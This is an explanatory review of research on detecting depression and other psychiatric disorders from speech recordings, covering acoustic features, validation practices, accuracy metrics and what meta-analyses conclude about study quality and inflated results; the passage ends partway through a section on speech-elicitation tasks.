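# Automated assessment of psychiatric disorders from speech: what systematic reviews conclude about study quality and generalisability

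## What does it mean to assess a psychiatric disorder from speech?

Automated assessment of psychiatric disorders from speech uses computer models to estimate, from a recording of someone talking, whether that person has a condition such as depression, schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, or how severe it is. Most of the research concerns depression. No blood test or scan settles these diagnoses, so clinicians rely on interviews, rating scales and questionnaires, which take time and depend on what patients remember and are willing to disclose. Speech is easier to collect, since every phone has a microphone. Researchers hope that software could identify people with a disorder who have never seen a clinician, or monitor patients between appointments.

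Many studies report accuracies above 80 or 90 per cent. How much we can trust these figures depends on who spoke, what they were asked to say, how the researchers decided who was ill, and which recordings they set aside for testing.

### Why illness might change the way people talk

Speaking requires finding words, ordering them, and coordinating breath, vocal folds, tongue and lips within fractions of a second. A disorder that disturbs thought, movement or feeling could therefore change how a person speaks. In depression, the usual explanation starts from psychomotor retardation, a slowing of movement and thought. Wadle, Ebner-Priemer and colleagues (2024), in *Speech Features as Predictors of Momentary Depression Severity*, describe how this slowing, together with lost energy and poor concentration, affects the vocal folds and makes speech slower, quieter and more monotonous. Clinicians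 had described the depressed voice as low, slow and hesitant long before anyone could measure it cheaply.

Flattened emotion is a symptom of schizophrenia. *Speech analysis and speech emotion recognition in mental disease* (Lombardo, Esposito and colleagues, 2025) covers a study in which 45 patients paused more, spoke more slowly and varied their pitch less than 35 healthy people. The illness can also make a speaker drift between ideas that a listener cannot connect. This shows in the words, so researchers look for it in transcripts. The review *Natural Language Processing and Schizophrenia* includes a study of automated measures of speech coherence. The measures had fair to good reliability when the researchers repeated them months later, but the scores also differed with the speakers' education, income and race.

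*Voice and speech as digital biomarkers of mental health* (Uy, Shaaban and Arnaout, 2026) covers 68 studies, 56 of them on depression, and tabulates the direction of change most often reported in depression. Most of the entries below are acoustic features, which are numbers computed from the sound of speech rather than the words.

| Feature | Studies measuring it, of 68 | Usual direction in depression |
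|---|---|---|
| Speech rate | 19 | Slower |
| Pauses | 27 | Longer or more frequent |
| Pitch | 47 | Lower on average, or less variable |
| Loudness | 38 | Quieter |
| Amount of speech | 23 | Less |
| Jitter (irregular pitch from one vocal-fold cycle to the next) | 24 | Mixed, often higher |
| Spectral coefficients (the shape of the sound's frequency spectrum) | 37 | No consistent direction |

Pitch is the weakest of these findings. *The Role of Voice Acoustics in Depression Assessment* (Cantor-Cutiva, Carrillo-González and colleagues, 2026) combined the six studies that gave usable figures for average pitch. Depressed speakers' pitch was 1.82 Hz lower, around one per cent of an ordinary speaking pitch, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.56). Individual studies disagreed on the direction of the difference. Depressed speakers in an American study averaged 142 Hz against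 151 Hz for the comparison group, while depressed women in an Iranian study averaged 215 Hz against 206 Hz.

Findings on pitch variability are also inconsistent. Wadle and colleagues describe a team that recorded 35 patients over six weeks of treatment and found that pitch became more varied in those who improved. A second team reanalysed recordings of the same patients, using conversation instead of reading aloud, and found the opposite. Wadle and colleagues then followed 22 hospital patients, with an average of 32 short phone recordings each. As depression eased, pauses shortened and speech quickened, as expected, but pitch became less variable. Martínez-Nicolás, Criado and colleagues (2025), in *Speech analysis for detecting depression in older adults*, found slower speech, longer pauses and lower intensity fairly consistently, but the pitch results conflicted and differed between men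 and women. Timing seems a more reliable sign of depression than pitch, but it is hardly specific to depression, because healthy ageing also slows speech and adds pauses.

Even a dependable difference between groups may reveal little about one person. Cao, Greiner and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI and Machine Learning Terminology in Medicine, Psychology, and Social Sciences* that a larger sample makes the estimate of each group's average more precise, and so makes the difference more significant, but does not reduce the overlap between the groups. In one study of 253 people from Lombardo and colleagues' review, those who scored as depressed had a smaller "vowel space" (roughly, how far apart a speaker's vowels sit in frequency). The difference had a p-value of 0.008 and a size of 0.43 standard deviations. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen depressed speaker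 has a smaller vowel space than a randomly chosen non-depressed speaker only about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. This overlap makes models that combine dozens or thousands of features appealing.

### From a recording to a decision

To assess a psychiatric disorder from speech, researchers first need to collect speech. In a study of depression, they might ask participants to hold a vowel, read a passage, describe a picture or answer set questions. Of the 68 studies that Uy and colleagues mapped, 54 used controlled tasks like these, 16 recorded freer conversation or storytelling, and three captured speech passively during daily life. The choice of task can affect the results. In one of the few studies to compare tasks directly, features from a picture description predicted loneliness, but features from free storytelling by the same people did not.

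Researchers record Ruth describing a picture for two minutes. Cantor-Cutiva and colleagues found microphones placed 15 to 30 centimetres from the speaker's mouth, and sampling rates from 8,000 measurements a second over the telephone to 44,100 on better equipment. A recording made at 8,000 a second holds nothing above 4,000 Hz, so most of the hiss in an "s" is missing. The researchers then clean the audio. Wadle and colleagues kept 716 of 899 phone videos, discarding those with faults such as a covered microphone, loud background noise or other people's voices, and ran noise-removal software on the videos they kept.

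Software now cuts Ruth's two minutes into, say, 40 segments of three seconds. Each segment gets her label, so if the study counts Ruth as depressed, all 40 count as depressed, including any in which she sounds cheerful. This gives the study more examples but no more people. One study of telephone calls in Martínez-Nicolás and colleagues' review had 671 utterances, but from only 32 speakers, four of whom had depression.

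Each segment then becomes a row of numbers. These can be acoustic features chosen in advance. Wadle and colleagues measured pitch variability as the spread of pitch values on a musical scale. They approximated pauses by the average length of stretches in which the vocal folds were not vibrating, though the folds are also still during consonants such as "s" and "t". For speech rate they needed a transcript, which they got from a speech recogniser. The numbers can also be an embedding, a list of numbers that a pretrained neural network uses to represent a stretch of speech or text. Emden, Richter and colleagues used sentence embeddings to predict depression questionnaire scores from 3,151 weekly voice diaries by 284 German-speaking adults. A clinician can hear whether Ruth pauses a lot, but no one can tell by listening what a single number in an embedding stands for.

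A classifier, a model trained on labelled examples to turn such numbers into a score, gives each of Ruth's segments a value between 0 and 1. The researchers still need one decision about Ruth. They might average the 40 scores, get 0.62, and flag her because 0.62 exceeds a threshold of 0.5, or they might classify each segment and take the majority result. A study that evaluates only the segments measures how well the classifier labels segments rather than people, and speakers with long recordings have more influence on its results.

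The last step is to compare the model's output with the reference standard, which is the diagnosis, clinician rating or questionnaire score that the study treats as correct. If Ruth's reference standard is a questionnaire score, a model that matches it perfectly also reproduces the questionnaire's mistakes.

### Training, tuning and testing

A model can overfit, meaning that it fits accidental quirks of the people it learned from and then does badly on anyone else. Researchers therefore divide their participants into three sets. With 200 participants, for example, the model might learn from a training set of 120. The researchers then try different settings, such as how complex the model may be, and keep those that work best on a validation set of 40. The remaining 40 form the test set, which they should use only once, at the end. The guide *Machine learning in GI endoscopy* (2020) warns that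 choosing settings based on test results in effect fits the model to the test set.

Small studies can rarely set aside 40 people for a single test, so many use cross-validation. In five-fold cross-validation, the researchers split the 200 people into five groups of 40, train on four groups, test on the fifth, and repeat until each group has served as the test. They report the average of the five results. Each time, they must choose features and settings using only the four training groups, which can mean running a second, smaller cross-validation within them. Cao and colleagues call for this "nested" procedure where it is needed to stop information leaking from the test group. Ruth's 40 segments must also stay together on one side of every split, since otherwise the model's results can improve because it was trained on her voice (speaker leakage).

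Researchers use the word "validation" for both tuning a model and testing it. The validation set in the example is a tuning set. It comes from the same collection as the training data, and the model's builders consult it repeatedly while they are still changing the model. In external validation, researchers test a finished model on data collected independently, from other people at another place or time. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2020), in *Inconsistency in the use of the term "validation"*, checked 201 papers on diagnosis from medical images and found that 118 used the word for tuning alone, 74 for testing alone and nine for both. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, a guideline for reporting prediction models, avoid the ambiguity by writing "evaluation data" for the data used to measure final performance. The careful test on Ruth's 40 held-out fellow participants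 is internal validation, because the same team recruited those people in the same way and recorded them on the same equipment. Cross-validation is also internal.

### What the scores measure

In an invented example, a model classifies each of 200 participants as depressed or not, without having trained on that person's data. According to the reference standard, 60 of them are depressed and 140 are not.

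| | Depressed | Not depressed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags | 45 | 28 | 73 |
| Model clears | 15 | 112 | 127 |
| Total | 60 | 140 | 200 |

Sensitivity is the share of ill people whom the model flags, here 45 of 60, or 75 per cent. Specificity is the share of people without the illness whom it clears, 112 of 140, or 80 per cent. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct, (45 + 112) / 200, or 78.5 per cent. Precision is the share of flagged people who are ill, 45 of 73, or 62 per cent. Precision depends heavily on how common the illness is in the sample. If 20 of the 200 people were depressed instead of 60, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce 15 correct flags and 36 false ones, and precision would fall to 29 per cent.

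Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Here it is 0.55, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is a perfect test. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, an average that stays low if either is low. It is 0.68 for the depressed group and 0.84 for the healthy group, when "not depressed" is treated as the class to detect. The macro-F1 is the average of these two scores, 0.76. If a paper reports "F1" without naming the class, the score could be any of these three F1 scores.

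The AUC is calculated from the model's scores, before anyone sets a threshold. It is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen ill person above a randomly chosen person without the illness, so the vowel-space difference described earlier corresponds to an AUC of about 0.62. A table of yes-or-no decisions loses most of the ordering of the scores, but an AUC can still be calculated from it by pairing each of the 60 ill people with each of the 140 people without the illness and counting ties as half. The result is 0.775, the average of sensitivity and specificity. The AUC from the original scores would usually be somewhat different, because it reflects every possible threshold.

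If the model instead labelled everyone healthy, it would be right about all 140 people without depression and miss all 60 with it. Only its accuracy would look respectable, at 70 per cent. Sensitivity, Youden's J and F1 for the depressed group would all be 0, the AUC would be 0.5, and the macro-F1 would drop to 0.41.

The same mistake is easy to make with real data sets. Much of the work on detecting depression from speech uses DAIC-WOZ, a public set of 189 English interviews. In it, 56 people are labelled depressed and 133 not depressed, so labelling everyone not depressed would be 70.4 per cent accurate. Lombardo and colleagues list a neural network that reached 76.27 per cent accuracy on this data set. If its test data had the same proportion of depressed people, the network beat that baseline by about six percentage points.

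The telephone study with four depressed speakers is a more extreme case. It reported an AUC of 0.76, with 64 per cent sensitivity and 78 per cent specificity. These rates presumably describe utterances, since 64 per cent of four people is not a whole number. Although the model had learned something, the rates imply an accuracy of about 77 per cent over the study's 50 depressed and 621 healthy utterances, below the 92.5 per cent that labelling every utterance healthy would achieve.

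### What the reviews do

Reviews of this literature differ in type, and each type supports different conclusions. A scoping review describes what a field has studied. Uy and colleagues found 1,524 records, screened the 1,392 left after removing duplicates, and included 68 studies. They then counted which disorders, tasks and features those studies covered. The count of 47 studies measuring pitch, for example, shows that researchers often measure it. Uy and colleagues did not grade each study's risk of bias or combine the results, and they caution that a high count of studies is not a measure of strong evidence.

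A systematic review covers a narrower question and aims to include every relevant study, using search terms and inclusion rules that others could repeat. It normally also includes an assessment of how well each study was done. Martínez-Nicolás and colleagues searched five databases for studies of depression in people over 55, and two reviewers screened the titles and abstracts independently. They ended with 16 studies, whose quality they assessed with standard checklists.

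A meta-analysis, usually done inside a systematic review, combines numerical results from several studies into one weighted average, giving more weight to more precise results. Cantor-Cutiva and colleagues used the random-effects version, which allows the true difference to vary from study to study. They could include only six of their 17 studies because the others had not published the necessary figures. Researchers can pool sensitivities and specificities in a similar way. They usually also report I², a measure of heterogeneity that gives the share of the variation between study results that chance alone does not explain. An I² near zero means that the studies differ about as much as expected by chance. At 90 per cent, most of the variation comes from something else, perhaps the patients, the speech task or the way the models were tested, and the average may describe none of the studies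 well. Averaging also does not remove an error that the studies share. If all of them tested their models too leniently, the pooled accuracy is too high, and a narrow margin of error only makes it look more trustworthy.

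## How accurate do the systematic reviews say these systems are?

Reviewers who have averaged the published results mostly found an accuracy of around 80 per cent, but their averages range from 66 to 87 per cent. Much of that variation comes from which results they included.

### From counting studies to averaging them

The first systematic review to cover a broad range of psychiatric disorders appeared in 2020. Earlier reviews had dealt only with depression and schizophrenia, and only with acoustic features. The reviewers searched ten years of research for studies that used speech to identify any disorder in the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, or to estimate its severity. They screened 1,395 studies and kept 127. Most concerned depression, schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, and the rest post-traumatic stress disorder, anxiety or eating disorders. About 80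 built predictive models, while the others only tested whether groups of speakers differed on average.

The team did not calculate an overall accuracy. They recorded each study's sample size, speech task, clinical evaluation, modelling method and performance in an online database. They concluded that speech technology could help with mental health assessment but faced many obstacles, and they asked above all for studies that compare several disorders and that follow the same people over time. In their advice on collecting data and building models, they stressed testing hypotheses, working openly, and checking that results can be reproduced and carry over to new people.

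Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic accuracy of deep learning using speech samples in depression*, produced the first pooled figures for detecting depression from speech. They included only studies that used deep learning (neural networks with many layers) and reported four counts: ill people flagged, ill people missed, healthy people flagged and healthy people cleared. Of the 209 articles they assessed in full, they excluded 56 that did not use deep learning, 57 that combined speech with other data such as video, and 71 that did not give the four counts. That left 25 studies, 16 of which used the DAIC-WOZ data set. To avoid counting the same interviews repeatedly, they kept only the most accurate model for each data set and averaged the remaining eight studies.

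Maran, Braquehais and colleagues (2025) used much less restrictive inclusion criteria in *Performance of Automatic Speech Analysis in Detecting Depression*. They accepted any algorithm and included conference papers and theses as well as journal articles. A study had to report only one usable measure, such as accuracy or sensitivity. They searched for studies up to April 2025 and included 105.

*Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning* (Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) covers 123 publications on models that detect depression from the words people say or write. Fisher and colleagues picked one result for each data set. Most of the material was transcribed speech, but 10 of the 56 studies that did not use DAIC-WOZ or its relatives used text messages, chat logs or text-based therapy. They excluded studies that relied only on social media, because annotators often decide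 who is depressed by reading the same posts that the model then classifies. They also required testing on an "external sample" but counted cross-validation as meeting that requirement, so most of the pooled results come from internal validation.

*AI-driven speech biomarkers for disease diagnosis and monitoring* (2025), published in *BMJ Evidence-Based Medicine*, has the widest scope of the reviews, covering 96 studies of 20 diseases. Its pooled figures for psychiatric disorders come from 11 studies with 2,577 participants.

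The table gives the pooled estimates, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets. Youden's J in the last column comes from the pooled sensitivity and specificity. Fisher and colleagues did not pool specificity, so their J comes from their pooled balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.71.

| Review | Studies pooled | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden's J |
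|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, best model per data set | 8 | 0.87 (0.81–0.93) | 0.82 (0.71–0.94) | 0.85 (0.78–0.91) | 0.67 |
| Maran and colleagues, best results | 47 to 86 | 0.81 (0.79–0.83) | 0.84 (0.81–0.86) | 0.83 (0.79–0.86) | 0.67 |
| Maran and colleagues, worst results | 34 to 65 | 0.66 (0.63–0.69) | 0.63 (0.58–0.68) | 0.60 (0.55–0.66) | 0.23 |
| Fisher and colleagues, language only | 16 to 43 | 0.80 (0.76–0.83) | 0.76 (0.68–0.83) | Not pooled | 0.42 |
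| *AI-driven speech biomarkers for disease diagnosis and monitoring*, psychiatric disorders | 11 | Not given | 0.80 (0.74–0.86) | 0.77 (0.69–0.84) | 0.57 |

The accuracies look more alike than the values of J. Language models have an accuracy of 0.80 but a balanced accuracy of only 0.71. Part of the difference may be that only 16 studies supplied balanced accuracy, against 43 for accuracy. The rest comes from unequal group sizes. For example, one study listed by Fisher and colleagues tried to detect depression from emails that 4,070 cancer patients, 127 of them depressed, had sent to their care teams. The model was 92.5 per cent accurate, but labelling every patient "not depressed" would have been about 97 per cent accurate. The model found 13 per cent of the depressed patients and correctly classified 95 per cent of the others as not depressed, which gives a J of 0.08.

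The BMJ Group review found higher pooled accuracy for cognitive and movement disorders than for psychiatric disorders. Sensitivity and specificity were 0.85 and 0.83 for cognitive disorders (J = 0.68) and 0.81 and 0.83 for movement disorders (J = 0.64), while J was 0.57 for psychiatric disorders. The confidence intervals overlap, so the ranking is uncertain. The psychiatric studies were also larger, averaging 234 participants against 77 in the cognitive studies and 43 in the movement studies, and small studies tend to overstate accuracy.

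The agreement around 80 per cent is not independent confirmation, because the same 189 people in the DAIC-WOZ data set influence several of these averages. A third of the studies in Maran and colleagues' review used DAIC-WOZ, and 73 of the 129 results in Fisher and colleagues' review came from it or related data sets. The figures also describe systems published by 2025 at the latest, many of them much older. The most common method in Maran and colleagues' review, used in 41 per cent of studies, was the support vector machine, a technique from the 1990s.

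### How reviewers pool results

Meta-analysts usually weight each study by the inverse of its sampling variance, which measures how much its result would vary if researchers repeated it with new people. For an accuracy of 0.80, the sampling variance is 0.8 × 0.2 / 50 = 0.0032 with 50 people and 0.000032 with 5,000, so the larger study would get a hundred times the weight, whereas a plain average would count the two equally.

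That makes sense if both studies are measuring the same thing, but an English interview with a virtual agent and a Mandarin reading task in a hospital probably have different true accuracies. A random-effects model allows for this by adding the between-study variance, which measures how widely the true accuracies are spread. The weight becomes

weight = 1 / (sampling variance + between-study variance).

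The eight accuracies that Liu and colleagues pooled range from 0.75 to 0.99, with a standard deviation of about 0.085, so the between-study variance is roughly 0.0073. Adding this to each study's sampling variance gives the large study only 1.4 times the weight of the small one.

The choice of weighting matters a great deal for Liu and colleagues' pooled accuracy. Of the 670,585 test samples in their eight studies, 663,978 (99 per cent) came from one study that had cut the DAIC-WOZ interviews into very short segments. Weighting by sampling variance alone would have given a pooled figure close to that study's own accuracy, 0.97. The random-effects model weights all eight studies almost equally. A plain unweighted average of the eight accuracies gives 0.87 with a confidence interval of 0.81 to 0.93, the same as the published result.

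To calculate I², reviewers start with Q, which adds up each study's squared distance from the pooled value, divided by its sampling variance. If chance were the only source of variation, Q would on average equal the number of studies minus one. I² is the excess as a share of the total:

I² = (Q − (number of studies − 1)) / Q.

Liu and colleagues report an I² of 99 per cent for accuracy. With eight studies, that means a Q of around 700, when chance alone would give about 7. Maran and colleagues report I² values from 94 to 99.9 per cent, and Fisher and colleagues report values from 98.4 to 99.7 per cent.

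I² compares the spread of the results with their sampling error, so an I² of 99 per cent does not mean that the results differ by 99 per cent, or show how many points apart they are. It rises as sampling error shrinks, and in this literature the sampling error is often tiny because studies wrongly treat speech segments from the same person as independent observations. An accuracy of 0.97 has a standard error of about 0.0002 if the sample is 663,978 segments, but about 0.012 if it is the 189 people who produced them. Counting segments therefore makes a study look about 60 times more precise than it is, and almost any difference from another study then counts as real.

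Where a study did not publish its counts, Fisher and colleagues multiplied its sensitivity by its total sample size, which they call a conservative approximation. This understates the uncertainty, because sensitivity depends only on the participants who are ill, and in DAIC-WOZ those are 56 of 189.

From the between-study variance that Fisher and colleagues published, one can calculate that the true accuracy of another, similar study would probably fall between about 0.50 and 0.94 (the 95 per cent range). The same calculation for Liu and colleagues' eight accuracies gives roughly 0.65 to 1. The confidence interval in Fisher and colleagues' abstract, 0.76 to 0.83, describes only the average accuracy. It gets narrower as researchers publish more studies, even if those studies disagree as much as before.

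An average of 0.80 fairly describes the middle of the published results. It does not predict how one system will do in one clinic, because the range includes both models that do no better than chance and models that are nearly perfect. The average also does not describe any test that someone could use, because it mixes different languages, tasks, algorithms and definitions of depression.

### The best and worst of many experiments

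A typical study in this field tests several feature sets with several algorithms and reports a result for each combination, so a reviewer has to decide which result represents the study. Maran and colleagues extracted the highest and lowest values of each measure and pooled the two sets separately, using a three-level model that accounts for variation between studies, variation between experiments in the same study, and sampling error. The 86 studies that reported accuracy supplied 148 "highest" values, and 65 studies supplied 114 "lowest" values.

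Pooling the best results gives an accuracy of 0.81, and pooling the worst gives 0.66. Precision was 0.81 and 0.64 respectively, in samples where on average 46 per cent of participants were depressed. Individual results varied far more, and even the "highest" accuracies ranged from 0.29 to 0.99.

In the earlier example of 200 people, 60 of them depressed, a model with the pooled best sensitivity and specificity would flag about 50 of the depressed people and 24 of the others. A model with the pooled worst values would flag 38 of the depressed people and 56 of the others. Someone flagged by the worse model would have a 40 per cent chance of being depressed, only a little more than the 30 per cent chance for a person picked at random from the sample.

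The best result is not a reliable measure of accuracy, even though a team would deploy its best model, because the highest of many scores reflects luck as well as skill. Suppose a team builds ten models, each of which would be right 70 per cent of the time in the long run, and tests each on 40 people. A single score would have a standard error of about seven percentage points. If the ten scores varied independently, the best would on average be about 0.81 and the worst about 0.59, although the models are equally good. (The match between 0.81 and Maran and colleagues' figure is a coincidence.) In practice, teams test their models on the same 40 people, so the scores rise and fall together and the gap is smaller. Some models are also better than others, but a reader who sees only the best score cannot tell how much of it was luck.

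The same thing can happen with a single model. Training usually involves random choices determined by a number called the seed. Sha, Qualter and colleagues, in *The Illusion of Detection* (2026), ran one simple classifier with 50 different seeds, and accuracy varied from 0.50 to 0.76. They also checked the 25 studies in Liu and colleagues' review and found that only one had used more than one seed, so any of the others could have reported a lucky run by accident.

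The worst results are not a fair estimate either, because bad luck lowers them just as good luck raises the best ones, and researchers often include a weak model on purpose as a baseline. A fairer estimate would be the score of a model that the researchers chose using tuning data and then tested once. Maran and colleagues' two averages do not give that score, though it probably lies between them.

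The J values of 0.67 and 0.23 need a further correction, because Maran and colleagues picked the highest and lowest values of sensitivity and specificity separately. For example, a study might test two models. Model A flags nearly everyone, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.20 (J = 0.15). Model B is more cautious, with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.90 (J = 0.50). Combining the highest sensitivity with the highest specificity gives a J of 0.85, which neither model achieved. Combining the lowest of each gives a J of −0.20, although both models beat guessing. Some models in the review were this lopsided, with sensitivity as low as 0.00 and specificity as low as 0.03.

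Accuracy is a rough check, since each accuracy figure comes from one model. When the ill and healthy groups are the same size, J equals twice the accuracy minus 1. The groups in these studies were nearly equal on average, so accuracies of 0.81 and 0.66 suggest J values of about 0.62 and 0.32. The gap between best and worst is still large, but about a third smaller than the gap calculated from the pooled sensitivities and specificities.

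### Why Liu and colleagues' figure is higher

Liu and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.87, six percentage points above even the best results in Maran and colleagues' review. The most visible reason is that Liu and colleagues chose their eight studies by taking the top model for each data set. This is a sensible way to avoid double counting, but it selects the highest results from those that researchers had already selected as their best.

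DAIC-WOZ, a collection of interviews, shows the effect. The 16 models in the review that were trained on it had accuracies from 0.54 to 0.97, with an average of 0.78. Liu and colleagues used the 0.97 in their pooled estimate. Sha and colleagues calculated Youden's J for each study, and for these 16 it ranges from −0.06, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.93, with an average of 0.49. Replacing the 0.97 with the average of 0.78 would lower the pooled accuracy from 0.87 to 0.84, even though it changes only one of the eight studies.

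The requirement for complete counts also led Liu and colleagues to exclude 71 otherwise eligible studies, nearly three times as many as they kept. It is hard to know whether this raised the average. Fisher and colleagues repeated their analysis without seven studies whose accuracy they had approximated from other measures, and the result did not change. That suggests incomplete reporting may not matter much, at least for language models.

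The restriction to deep learning may explain some of the difference, since Maran and colleagues found that neural networks had higher best accuracies than other algorithms. Maran and colleagues also say that Liu and colleagues used only journal papers, but two of the eight pooled studies are conference papers. Sha and colleagues found evidence of leakage between training and test data, or a high risk of it, in four of the eight studies.

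Judged by Youden's J, Liu and colleagues' result is no better than Maran and colleagues' best results, at 0.67 for both. Liu and colleagues' pooled figures look inconsistent, however. Accuracy is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity, so in any single study it must lie between them, yet their pooled accuracy (0.87) is higher than both their pooled sensitivity (0.82) and their pooled specificity (0.85). Reviewers pool each measure separately, which can produce small mismatches like this. But the eight sensitivities in their table average 0.88, and the studies were weighted almost equally, so the pooled sensitivity should have been close to that. At least one study probably entered the sensitivity calculation with a different number from the one in the table. Using 0.88 as the pooled sensitivity would raise Liu and colleagues' J to about 0.73.

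### Studies that nobody published

If researchers are more likely to publish a model that works, every average of published results is too high. Reviewers look for this publication bias with a funnel plot, which graphs each study's result against its precision. Small studies should scatter widely on both sides of the average and large ones should cluster near it, forming a funnel. If small studies with poor results are missing, one side of the funnel has a gap.

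Liu and colleagues found a slight gap of this kind and concluded that small studies with low accuracy were less likely to be published. That would be expected, but with so few studies a gap can easily arise by chance.

Fisher and colleagues had more data and ran two formal checks. Egger's test, which checks whether a funnel plot is lopsided, was not significant for accuracy (p = 0.25). The trim-and-fill method estimates how many studies are missing, adds hypothetical ones to make the plot symmetrical, and recalculates the average. It added no studies for accuracy and one for balanced accuracy, lowering the average balanced accuracy from 0.71 to 0.70.

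This is mildly reassuring, but the tests are weak here. They look for a relation between a study's size and its result, and with true accuracies spread from about 0.50 to 0.94, a modest relation would be hard to see. Precision is also hard to measure when one person can contribute many texts. One study in the review had 3,000 text messages from an unclear number of people. Fisher and colleagues also took the best model from each study. If large and small teams both report their best models, the whole funnel plot shifts towards higher accuracy but can stay symmetrical, so the tests would not detect the shift.

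Maran and colleagues describe no funnel plot or equivalent test for publication bias. They instead addressed selective reporting within studies by pooling the worst results as well as the best. They also included 55 conference papers and two theses, which may be easier to publish with modest results than journal articles. Accuracy did not differ significantly by publication type, which counts against the idea that journals in particular favour high scores. However, this comparison cannot show how many teams trained a model, got a poor result and never wrote it up.

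## How much do the studies differ from one another?

The I² values above 90 per cent mean that the studies' results differ by more than chance would explain. Researchers differ in how they decide who is ill, what they ask people to say, whom they recruit, and whether they record new speech or use someone else's recordings. Two studies that both report 80 per cent accuracy may therefore have measured different things.

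### Who counts as depressed

Of the 105 studies that Maran and colleagues reviewed, 51 (48.6 per cent) used the PHQ-8 or PHQ-9, which are self-report questionnaires, as their reference standard. The PHQ-8 has eight questions about recent symptoms such as low mood, poor sleep and tiredness, each scored from 0 to 3. Researchers usually count people who score 10 or more out of 24 as depressed. Another 23 studies used the Beck Depression Inventory, which is also a self-report questionnaire. Ten used the Hamilton scale, which a clinician fills in, and ten used DSM criteria. Only a handful used a structured diagnostic interview, and eight did not report how they decided who was depressed.

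Clinical assessment was more common in the review by Uy and colleagues, where 45 of 68 studies (66 per cent) used a diagnostic interview or a clinician-rated scale and 20 (29 per cent) relied on self-report alone. Part of the difference probably comes from the databases searched. Maran and colleagues searched two engineering databases, and more than half of their studies are conference papers. Uy and colleagues searched PubMed, PsycINFO and Scopus, and they acknowledge that they may have missed technical work. An engineering team can quickly download labelled recordings, but it needs patients and clinicians to get diagnoses.

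A questionnaire score measures how many symptoms a person reports, and how often. A clinician making a diagnosis also judges whether the symptoms disrupt the person's life and whether something else, such as bereavement or a physical illness, explains them better. Suppose that clinicians diagnose depression in 60 of 200 people, and that a questionnaire gives the same result for 85 per cent of those with the diagnosis and 85 per cent of those without it. The questionnaire classifies 72 people as depressed, of whom 51 have the diagnosis and 21 do not. A model that matched the clinicians perfectly would have a sensitivity of 71 per cent and a specificity of 93 per cent when scored against the questionnaire, which gives a Youden's J of 0.64. A model that matched the questionnaire perfectly would have a J of 1 against the questionnaire but only 0.70 against the diagnoses.

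Muntean-Codrea, Nemeș and colleagues (2026), in *Voice-Based Screening of Depression and Anxiety Using Machine Learning and Deep Learning*, accepted only results checked against a clinician's assessment. They argue that the PHQ-8, PHQ-9 and Beck inventory are tools for screening and monitoring, so accuracy against them is not evidence of diagnostic accuracy. This rule excluded the DAIC-WOZ interviews, the most widely used data in the field. When a study used both clinician assessments and self-report questionnaires, they kept only the results based on clinician assessments. They settled the exact wording of the rule while reading the full articles, which is later than ideal, but their reason for the rule does not depend on what the studies found.

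The 37 evaluations that met the stricter rule, from 34 studies, still scored well, with a median AUC of 0.861 and a median F1 of 0.856 among those that reported these measures. Muntean-Codrea and colleagues warn that testing a model only on data from its own small sample inflates such figures, so the medians don't show whether speech predicts a diagnosis better than it predicts a questionnaire score. Diagnoses are also imperfect. Maran and colleagues cite field trials in which clinicians applying the DSM-5 criteria for major depression to the same patients agreed little.

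Results depend on the cut-off for depression as well as the instrument. In *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks*, Ishikawa and Duke (2026) trained a model on one set of Chinese interviews and tested it on 62 people from another, for whom clinicians had recorded Hamilton scores. The model's macro-F1 was 0.127 when a score of at least 8 counted as depressed, 0.361 with a cut-off of 17, and 0.446 with a cut-off of 24. The model's predictions were the same each time, so macro-F1 rose only because the definition of depression changed. All three figures match what a model would get by labelling everyone "not depressed" if 53, 27 and 12 of the 62 people reached the respective cut-offs.

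### What researchers ask people to say

Uy and colleagues classed the speech task as controlled in 79 per cent of studies, while Maran and colleagues found "free speech" in 72 per cent. These categories can overlap, because Uy and colleagues call a task controlled if everyone gets the same prompt, such as a picture to describe or set questions to answer, and Maran and colleagues seem to count speech as free if the speaker chooses the words. In the clinician-labelled evaluations that Muntean-Codrea and colleagues reviewed, 35 per cent mixed several tasks, 30 per cent used structured clinical interviews, 27 per cent used reading and only 8 per cent used spontaneous speech.

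When speakers read the same text aloud, any difference between them must come from their voices, and a model can learn nothing from word choice. An interview lets people reveal what is on their minds, but their responses depend partly on personality and motivation.

Few researchers have compared speech tasks directly. Uy and colleagues describe two studies that did. In one, a picture description predicted loneliness but storytelling did not. In the other, the passage that people read introduced its own pitch variation, so measured pitch reflected the text as well as the speaker's mood.

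The most careful comparison is a randomised experiment by Bauer, Gerczuk and colleagues (2024), *Optimizing Speech Elicitation Tasks for Machine Learning-Based Depression Assessment*. They used a structured clinical interview to diagnose participants, and recruited 48 people with major depression, 48 with milder symptoms that did not amount to a diagnosis, and 48 who had never been depressed, matched for age and gender. About 30 days later on average, the researchers induced a low mood in everyone and recorded them reading aloud scripted statements that contradict depressive thoughts. A random half of each group received instructions and feedback on sounding as convincing as possible, while the other half received no instruction about their voice. Bauer and colleagues expected the instruction to widen the gap between the groups, because depressed people would find it hard to sound convinced.

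They then trained separate models for the two conditions, using three sets of features: speech rhythm, a standard set of acoustic features, and embeddings from a pretrained network. The table shows the results of ten-fold cross-validation in which no speaker appeared in both training and test data. Guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 0.50.

| Features | Balanced accuracy, told to sound convincing | Balanced accuracy, no instruction | Sensitivity, told to sound convincing | Sensitivity, no instruction |
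|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhythm | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.00 |
| Standard acoustic set | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Embeddings | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.46 |

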